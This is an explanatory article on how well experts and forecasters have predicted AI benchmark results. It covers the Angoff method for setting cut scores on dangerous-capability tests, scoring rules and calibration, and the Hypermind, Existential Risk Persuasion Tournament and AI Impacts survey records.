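# Track record of expert predictions of AI performance on tests and benchmarks

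## What experts are asked to predict, and how a prediction is scored

Expert predictions of AI performance are people's forecasts of how well AI systems will do on tests they have not yet taken. Some forecasters are domain experts, who specialize in AI or in the subject a test covers. Others are superforecasters, generalists who proved accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare AI models. A single question or task in a test is called an item. Research groups, charities and forecasting platforms have collected these predictions for roughly a decade, sometimes offering prize money, and enough results are now known to check the forecasts against them.

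The track record of expert predictions matters for safety testing. AI developers check new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and someone has to decide which test result would cross the threshold for concern. Nobody can run the real experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that evaluators instead measure the model on proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on the relevant science, and infer the dangerous capability from the results. The thresholds tend to be loosely worded. Under OpenAI's 2023 risk framework, quoted in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, one of two ways for a model to reach the "high" level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk was to give "meaningfully improved assistance" that let people with basic training create a threat.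 *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues for settling such thresholds while the evaluation is being designed, to avoid arguments about them once the results are in.

A panel of experts may therefore have to turn a sentence like OpenAI's into a number of correct answers. One way is to imagine a borderline dangerous model, a hypothetical model just capable enough to count as dangerous under the threshold's definition, and estimate its chance of answering each item correctly, called the item probability. Nobody has such a model to test, so the best available guide to how far to trust the panel's estimates is how well experts have predicted the results of real models.

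### The Angoff method

Examiners of people have faced a version of this problem for decades, and they usually set pass marks with the Angoff method. William Angoff proposed it in 1971, and Ricker's *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006) traces the version in common use today to a footnote. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* describes the procedure. An organiser recruits judges (research favours 10 to 15), agrees with them what a borderline candidate knows and can do, and lets them practise. Each judge then reads every item and writes down the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right. A judge who finds probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would succeed. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects a borderline candidate to get. The organiser averages these sums across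 judges, sometimes after dropping the highest and lowest, to get the pass mark, or cut score. On an AI safety test, evaluators treat a model that scores at or above the cut score as having crossed the threshold.

On a four-item test, a judge might estimate that the borderline dangerous model has a 0.2 chance of answering the hardest item correctly, 0.5 and 0.6 on the next two, and 0.9 on the easiest. These add up to 2.2 expected correct answers out of 4, so this judge's cut score is 55%. If the hardest item is a multiple-choice question with five options, 0.2 is the lowest sensible estimate, because a blind guess succeeds one time in five.

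The cut score is the borderline candidate's *expected* score, so even if every judgment is right, a borderline candidate reaches it only about half the time, as Zieky and Perie point out. The odds can be worse on a very short test. A model can't get 2.2 items right, so in the example it needs three, and a model with the four probabilities given would get three or more about 37% of the time (assuming that success on each item is independent of the others). Zieky and Perie expect policymakers to move the cut score after the judges have finished, in whichever direction reduces the more harmful error. Their clearest example is the licensing of airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. Clearing a dangerous model seems to be a similar case.

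Researchers have long disagreed about whether judges can do this task. Ricker's review cites one critic who called picturing a group of borderline examinees a "nearly impossible cognitive task", but also a 1999 study by Goodwin in which judges' estimates differed from borderline candidates' real success rates by only 0.03 on average. Judges struggled in other studies in the review, in one case even when estimating results for the whole group of examinees. Medical educators still use the method, with added rounds of discussion, and Kassab, in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, describes the central step as cognitively challenging.

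Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart report in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* that earlier research found judges overestimate students on hard questions and underestimate them on easy ones, so their estimates bunch towards the middle. On an exam that mixes easy and hard questions, these errors partly cancel in the sum, which may explain why the average gap can be small even when judges estimate single questions poorly. On a safety test made mostly of hard questions, the errors would all push the cut score up.

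Tavakol and colleagues also had eight clinical teachers rate two 90-question exams that 358 final-year medical students had sat. The teachers' average ratings correlated strongly with the success rates implied by a statistical model of the students' answers. This is encouraging, but a correlation mainly shows that the teachers put the questions in roughly the right order. If a panel rated every question 20 points too low, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with the success rates, but its cut score would be badly wrong.

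Zieky and Perie consider the judgments so hypothetical that they want a "reality check" against real test takers whenever possible. This is usually possible for a school exam, because the teachers on the panel have taught students near the borderline and the exam board can look up how students did on similar questions. A panel on AI danger can look at how existing models answer the items, but it must guess how a model on the borderline of being dangerous would differ from them, and models of similar overall strength may fail different items.

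### Four kinds of prediction

Nobody can directly check item probabilities for a hypothetical model, so the evidence has to come from predictions about real systems. Researchers have collected four kinds of evidence, some much more relevant to the panel's task than others.

A *score forecast* is a prediction of the score AI will reach on a test by a given date. Around the start of 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, asked 421 people to predict, among other things, the best score by December 31st on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Score forecasts are the most common kind, and they would show the panel whether experts recognise strong results as plausible before they happen. But each one combines two guesses: how capable the best model will be on that date, and how well a model that capable would do on that test. The panel needs only the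 second, because the threshold already fixes how capable its imaginary model is. An expert whose forecast was wrong because a laboratory released a strong model six months earlier than she expected may still be good at judging which questions are hard.

A *date forecast* predicts when AI will reach a given achievement. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviews a tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. One question was the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. Such forecasts would help a panel judge how soon it needs a cut score, but would be little help in deciding where to set it.

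A forecast can miss the score by a lot and the date by only a little, or the reverse, because records move in jumps. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, as of June 30th, 2022. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a system scored 50.3%, and that its makers published the result on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, based on figures in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

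A *single-item prediction* is closest to the panel's job. A judge reads one question and states the chance that a specified model answers it correctly, and the organisers then test the model on that question. Enough of these predictions would show the panel whether experts know which questions are hard for AI, which may not be the ones that are hard for people. The results would not fully carry over to the panel's job, because the judge in such a study considers a real, named model with published scores, while the panel has only the definition of a danger level.

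The last kind, an *uplift prediction*, estimates how much better people do a real task with AI help than without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes human uplift trials, in which evaluators measure how far participants get with a difficult or dangerous task when an AI system assists them. An uplift prediction includes no item probabilities, but it may matter most, because whether a model is "dangerous" or "borderline" depends on what it lets people do. If panel members misjudge how much a model with a given level of knowledge helps people, they will picture the wrong model at the start, and that mistake will affect every item probability they write down.

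### Scoring a prediction

In an invented example, a group of experts forecasts next year's best score on a benchmark. Their median forecast is 30%, and their 90% interval, the range they expect to contain the result nine times in ten, is 20 to 45%. The actual score is 60%. The signed error is the predicted value minus the actual one, here 30 − 60 = −30 percentage points, and the minus sign shows that the prediction was too low. A forecaster who is 30 points low on one benchmark and 30 points high on the next has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of 30, which means the forecaster is inaccurate but doesn't lean in either direction. The experts' interval also missed the result. Good 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so one miss proves little, but this result was 15 points above the top of a range only 25 points wide, which suggests that the experts were too sure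 of themselves.

Percentage points can understate the size of a miss near the top of the scale. Raising a test score from 85% to 95% adds only 10 points but eliminates two thirds of the remaining failures. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). For 30% the odds are 0.43 and the log-odds −0.85; for 60% they are 1.5 and 0.41, a log-odds gap of about 1.25. The gap between 85% and 95% is 1.21, so on this scale predicting 85% when the result is 95% is nearly as large a miss as predicting 30% when the result is 60%.

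Log-odds are also useful for a panel because the simplest form of item response theory, the family of models that Tavakol and colleagues used, sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the test taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Someone who underrates an AI model's ability by 1.25 therefore predicts log-odds that are 1.25 too low on every item. The resulting error in probability is larger on a hard item, where a true 0.47 becomes 0.2, than on an easy one, where a true 0.97 becomes 0.9.

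Yes/no questions need other measures. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both. If an event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on Brier and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 on log loss, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 and 0.69.

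| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Log loss, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log loss, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Log loss separates very confident wrong forecasts more than the Brier score does, because its penalty for near-certainty in the wrong answer has no limit. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching Olympiad gold as early as it did, in July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, look about equally bad, but their log losses, 3.77 and 2.45, are much further apart. For comparison, across a whole set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an average Brier score of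 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model.

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome because the plain gap rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 30% chance of getting an item right. If the penalty is the plain gap, her expected penalty is 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%, so she does better by misreporting her belief. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 10% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The same is true of log loss. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) distinguishes rewarding honesty from rewarding quality. For example, a forecaster who sincerely answers 50% to every item is honest but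 gives no useful information.

Item probabilities are also yes/no forecasts, one per item, so the same scoring rules apply once a real model has taken the test. If a real model in the four-item example gets the two easier items right and the two harder ones wrong, the judge who said 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 gets an average Brier score of 0.115. A second judge, who had the order of difficulty backwards and said 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, scores 0.515, which is worse than guessing 50% on every item. Yet both judges' probabilities sum to 2.2, so they give the same cut score. A cut score can therefore be right even when the item judgments behind it are useless. Anyone who wants to know whether a panel can judge individual items, and not just the total, has to score the items separately.

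Scoring a forecast requires agreement on what happened. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report a "high" level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by the end of 2025, and the median answer was 30%. OpenAI then rewrote its framework. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question ambiguous, which would have left the forecasts unscored. Epoch AI's later review lists it as a yes, which gives the 30% forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

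### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. It has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single one can be right by luck. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. About 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value.

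In Epoch AI's table for the 2025 survey, 87.0% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the final SWE-bench Verified score, 70.0% contained the final score on Cybench (a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks), and 57.7% contained the combined revenue of three AI companies. Respondents seem to have been somewhat overconfident about revenue and cybersecurity, and to have given rather wide ranges on coding. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because each one comes from over a hundred people predicting the same number. If that number is unusually high, most of the intervals miss together.

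A single forecaster can also be scored by the percentile of their forecast distribution at which each true result falls. In Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, the true result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile, and the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell at the 66th. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles. Steinhardt's results are consistent with that, though he notes that there are only two. When results keep landing in the far right tail, as they did for the forecasters he paid the year before, the forecasts were too low or too narrow. The platform those forecasters used may have contributed, because it capped how wide a distribution they could enter. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought it 40% likely that without the cap his 90% interval would have contained the 2022 MMLU result.

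Calibration isn't enough, because a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is also calibrated. The other test is to compare the experts with a baseline, a forecast so simple that an expert ought to beat it. The "no change" baseline predicts that next year's value will equal today's, and the trend baseline extends the recent rate of change. Suppose the score on the invented benchmark above was 15% a year before the forecast and 25% when the forecast was made. The no-change baseline is then 25%, and a straight-line trend gives 35%. The result was 60%, so the experts' forecast of 30% was more accurate than no change but less accurate than the straight line. Extending the trend in log-odds instead gives about 39%, so the trend baseline depends on the choice of scale.

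In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the past trend, across the 38 questions that had resolved. These included questions about climate technology and weapons as well as AI. The institute attributes the result partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend. Beating the no-change rule shows very little on a benchmark where the record jumps from 7% to 50%, because the rule's forecast is so poor there.

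A baseline also needs to start from the correct score. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. They later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model.

### Three traps in the record

Most forecasts of benchmark scores are judged against the highest score reported. Steinhardt's questions asked for the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system", which doesn't specify what a system may use or how many attempts it gets. His 2023 question on the MATH benchmark resolved at 69.6%, but soon after it closed, a commenter pointed out that GPT-4 with a code interpreter had reached 84.3%. Another replied that the higher score should not count because the test assumed no calculators. Binksmith and colleagues rejected OpenAI's 71.7% for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified because it took the best of five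 attempts, but the starting record they listed for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, took the best of 128 attempts at each problem.

A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. Respondents to the same survey saw a score of about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, based on OpenAI's own evaluation. Epoch AI's runs of o3 reached about 18.7%, and its runs determined the answer to the survey question at the end of the year.

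Luck also raises the best score among several systems. If ten equally good systems take a 40-item test and each has a 50% chance of getting any item right, the best of them will typically score around 62%. But the best published score can be too low if developers withhold strong results, as many respondents expected them to do with Cybench. These problems don't apply to the panel, which predicts how one specified model will perform under stated conditions. The panel should still write those conditions down, because a model with a 0.2 chance of answering an item in one attempt has a 0.67 chance if it gets five independent attempts and only the best one counts.

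If experts' forecasts for five benchmarks are all too low, that may be closer to one piece of evidence that they underestimate AI than to five. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld (a test of computer use) correlate strongly with scores on the coding and cybersecurity tests in the survey, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying capability level. If so, a better general model raises all the scores at once. The usual correction divides the number of questions *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Five questions with a correlation of 0.7 therefore provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

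When many questions depend on the same cause, a forecaster can also look skilled by getting one guess right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, who picks a winner of the presidential election and makes every other forecast conditional on that pick. Half the time, the whole set of forecasts will look brilliant. The example concerns AI forecasters, but a person who based every forecast in 2021 on the assumption that AI progress would be fast would have had the same advantage, whether through skill or luck.

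**Surprising misses get more publicity than forecasts that turned out roughly right.** One reader commented on Steinhardt's 2022 post about the missed forecast on the MATH benchmark that it had probably made them feel gloomier about AI risk than anything else on the site that year. Selection also affects which questions are asked and who answers them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and Steinhardt suspects that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than their colleagues.

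The date forecasts that can be scored early are a skewed sample. If someone predicted 2040 for a milestone and it arrives in 2025, the error is known immediately, but if it won't arrive until 2060, the error can't be known until 2040. Early results will therefore include more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if forecasters have no bias.

Checking a whole set of questions fixed in advance gives a fuller picture than looking only at famous misses. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, analysed 111 AI questions that it had commissioned on the forecasting platform Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved clearly. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat guess over the possible range. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The famous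 benchmark misses would not have revealed the overestimates, although a panel setting a cut score has more reason to care about the underestimates. None of the biggest misses was a close call caused by a record-breaking paper that appeared the day before the deadline.

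## Predictions made from 2016 to 2022: mathematics, general knowledge and named tasks

The best-known failure to predict AI progress comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened in August 2021. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30th of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. MATH and MMLU tested language models, while the other two tested machine vision. Something Something v2 required a system to name the action in a short video clip, and adversarial CIFAR-10 required it to classify small images that an attacker had altered to cause errors.

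A year later, the forecasters had done reasonably well on vision and badly on language. Their median forecast for Something Something v2 was 73.0%, and the result was 75.3%. They expected 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10, and the best system scored somewhat lower. They expected the MMLU record to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to about 68%. Their largest error was on MATH, where they forecast 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, so the forecast was almost 38 points too low.

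The contestants had entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could also check how surprised they should have been. Both vision results landed where the distributions had at least some weight, but both language results landed in the far right tail. Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 that the contestants had considered any MATH score above 20% by June 2022 extremely unlikely. The contestants' median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had at first found surprisingly high. AI came within two points of it three years early.

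Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were careless or hampered by the platform's cap on how wide a distribution could be. The cap doesn't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, the contestant who blamed it for part of his miss on MMLU, thought it about 90% likely that the 2022 MATH result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 using a tool with no cap. The team thought there was only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better in 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

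AI researchers would probably have done worse than the contestants, though the evidence is thin because almost none of them wrote down a prediction. Steinhardt thought the contestants' MATH forecasts were too aggressive, and he believes he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

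### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. They were slightly too high for MATH, which reached 69.6%, and somewhat too low for MMLU, which reached 86.4%. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, and he judged it slightly better. The Hypermind contestants got MATH roughly right this time but were again far off on MMLU. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when he published his forecasts, and he called it too low then because simply combining two existing systems seemed likely to score about 74%.

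He attributed the better showing by researchers (himself and the AI experts in a tournament that ran in the same year) partly to who had chosen to register a forecast and partly to effort. The opinions he had heard in 2021 came from hallway conversations, while the 2022 forecasts were formal numbers with a little money attached. He thought experts could forecast well given some training and the right incentives. That may be right, but forecasters in 2022, unlike those in 2021, also knew that a language model had just jumped from 7% to 50% on MATH. Anyone who took that result seriously would have raised their forecasts even without a prize.

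Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right, which few forecasters do. On MATH he had listed several possible improvements and guessed that together they might add about 14 points. Most of them did happen, and the actual gain was about 19 points, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write solutions in short, separate steps. But he had forgotten that bigger models are usually trained on more data too, and that a new record-holder can be worse in some respects than the old one. The GPT-4 version, for example, was trained on 1.5 billion words and symbols of specialised mathematical text, against 26 billion for its predecessor. On MMLU he correctly expected the gains to come from better general-purpose models. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt and no special training for the test.

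Forecasters can err partly because they lack information that others have. One contestant declined to forecast MMLU in 2022 because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before OpenAI published it. He also suspected that Hypermind's display of current records lowered uninformed contestants' forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same two benchmarks appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of the most striking results concerned AI,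 and the institute's review gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probability assigned to the outcome is presumably the share of the forecast at or beyond the result, since a forecast spread over many possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact one. On this reading, the superforecasters thought AI had about a one in eleven chance of doing at least as well on MATH as it did. For the Olympiad, the figure is the chance of a gold medal by July 2025. In the percentiles Steinhardt used, 9.3% means that the result fell at about the 91st percentile of the forecast, and 43.5% means about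 the 56th. All eight numbers are below 50%, but if a group's forecasts leaned neither way, about half of its numbers would be above 50%.

Steinhardt's review of the tournament's early forecasts shows part of the reason. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. The model Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due, and the superforecasters then raised their forecasts. The domain experts' first-stage forecasts were already much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time. In later stages, at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Both groups' final forecasts were still too low.

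Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Using the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one kind of forecaster over the other.

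On AI, the domain experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four questions. The experts also forecast faster technical progress in other fields, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. The experts' better results on AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology, which suited the one field that beat expectations, but four questions are too few to separate the effect of optimism from that of knowledge.

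### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the last round in September 2026.

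Analysts calculate the predicted year for a task from survey answers. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls that can change the result a great deal. For example, a table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, shows that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation within 100 years, or by 2116. People usually quote 2138 from the same round, and most of the gap probably comes from combining the answers differently.

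In 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the predictions with what had happened by then. He used the year in which the researchers, taken together, thought a task was as likely as not to be achievable. These are ten of the 32 tasks:

| Task | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | Done, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
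| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
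| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts look very good. By Alexander's count, six tasks arrived earlier than predicted and six later, and only one result, *Angry Birds*, fell outside the researchers' 90% interval. Cotra and Piper noticed that language and programming came sooner than the researchers expected, and games and robotics came later.

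The 2022 forecasts look very inaccurate, although the questions were the same. Nine tasks came sooner than predicted, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none came later. AI had already done three of the nine when the survey went out. For example, the researchers predicted 2027 for the poker task, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019. The researchers may have assumed that AI could not yet do any task on the list, which would make it unfair to count those three as errors. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it could do five more of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

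The panel did well in 2016 and badly in 2022, and Alexander suspects that the researchers were choosing a number of years that felt right. "About six years" sounds sensible in any year for a task that seems moderately hard, and it will be correct if the survey happens to take place six years before AI can do the task. He tested this by comparing the two surveys. If the researchers had a stable view of when AI would be able to do a task, the predicted year would stay the same, and if they always gave the same number of years, it would move by six. The median prediction moved by three years, halfway between the two.

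The forecast dates for human-level AI also fit this suspicion up to 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey in late 2019 that included some of the 2016 respondents, found a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Newly contacted researchers gave similar answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2059 in the 2022 round, then became much earlier after ChatGPT. The table below combines figures from Alexander, the paper on the 2023 round by Grace and colleagues (2025), and an article on the newest round in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

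| Round | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the two columns describe nearly the same event, and the answers differ by 56 years even in the latest round. In 2016, researchers also gave inconsistent answers about a task that can be checked, sorting unfamiliar images into classes. When asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this, they said 2020, but when asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026, they also said 50%. These answers suggest that they did not have a settled opinion.

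The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The newest round probably has the opposite problem as well. Portfolio reports that about 10% of those invited replied. It adds that staff at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to know what unreleased models can do, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

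### What counts as done

Alexander calls his own grading hard and subjective, and some of the record depends on it. The survey describes each task in only a sentence, without the score and deadline that a benchmark question has. AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when it asks about human-level AI. Pluribus passes the poker test by that standard, although no program has played in the World Series of Poker, but it fails by a stricter one. Comparisons with "the best humans" or "an expert" also don't specify which humans, how many attempts or who judges.

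Alexander's article contains examples of the difficulty. Its table of the 2016 predictions lists two tasks as done, transcribing speech in a variety of accents and building a 3D scene from a video, but its table of the 2022 predictions lists both as not done. Without these two, four tasks would have been done earlier than the 2016 forecast and six later, and the 2016 researchers would look somewhat too optimistic. Similarly, the table dates the history essay to 2023, which makes the 2016 prediction exactly right, but the article's introduction says that AI started writing high school essays in 2022.

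The errors in the 2022 forecasts are too large to be explained by a year or two of doubt. The mathematics predictions did improve a lot, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027. The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 suggests that 2027 was much closer to the truth.

### What the forecasters did not foresee

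Two developments explain most of the language surprises: step-by-step reasoning, and the amount of money and data that companies would put into bigger models.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. This conclusion was correct. When Steinhardt's contest opened, the published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, older OpenAI models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Minerva was trained on large amounts of mathematical text, wrote out its solutions step by step, generated many solutions to each problem, and gave the most common answer. A forecaster who accepted the paper's argument could still have made a very inaccurate prediction by assuming that the better algorithms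 would take years to arrive.

Small gains on each step can produce a large jump in the final score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the problem about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly, a benchmark that marks only final answers can show almost no progress for years and then a large gain at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar case, in which models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Anyone who could have measured accuracy on single steps in 2021 might have been much less surprised by the 2022 results on MATH.

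A commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that when a benchmark is new and few people have tried it, early scores are a poor guide to later ones. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump that later surprised people on MATH. The forecasters could have looked this up, and it would have justified a much wider distribution.

Tournament participants also underestimated the scale of AI training. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra, writing with Piper in 2023, expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. The domain experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters but lowered them during the tournament's debates. Discussion among well-informed people usually improves forecasts, but here it seems to have made the better-informed group less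 accurate.

### One surprise or many

A sceptic could say that these errors amount to a single mistake, underestimating language models, because MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad and the essay-writing tasks all depend on them. Of the nine tasks achieved earlier than the 2022 survey predicted, ChatGPT alone achieved five and three had been achieved before the survey began, so the list contains at most two or three separate forecasting errors.

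The tournament figures allow a rough test of calibration. If a group is perfectly calibrated and its four AI questions are independent, the four probabilities it assigned to the outcomes should behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, and the chance that they add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24 for *s* below 1. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389 and the experts' to 0.985. A calibrated group would get sums that low about 0.1% and 4% of the time, respectively. If the four questions are effectively one question, the chances are instead the averages in the table, about 10% and 25%. In that case, the superforecasters were somewhat unlucky or somewhat too cautious, and the experts' record is consistent with no bias.

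The sceptic is probably only partly right. The results don't all move together. In 2023 Steinhardt's forecast was too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, and the two scores had risen for partly different reasons. The Hypermind contestants also missed MMLU in the same direction two years running, the second time after seeing how wrong their first forecast had been. But the vision benchmarks, laundry and *Angry Birds* show no sign of people underestimating AI in general. The sceptic is right that the early record shows a bias about language models taking written tests and is little evidence about AI as a whole. Tests for dangerous knowledge are usually written tests for language models, so the same bias may affect forecasts of them.

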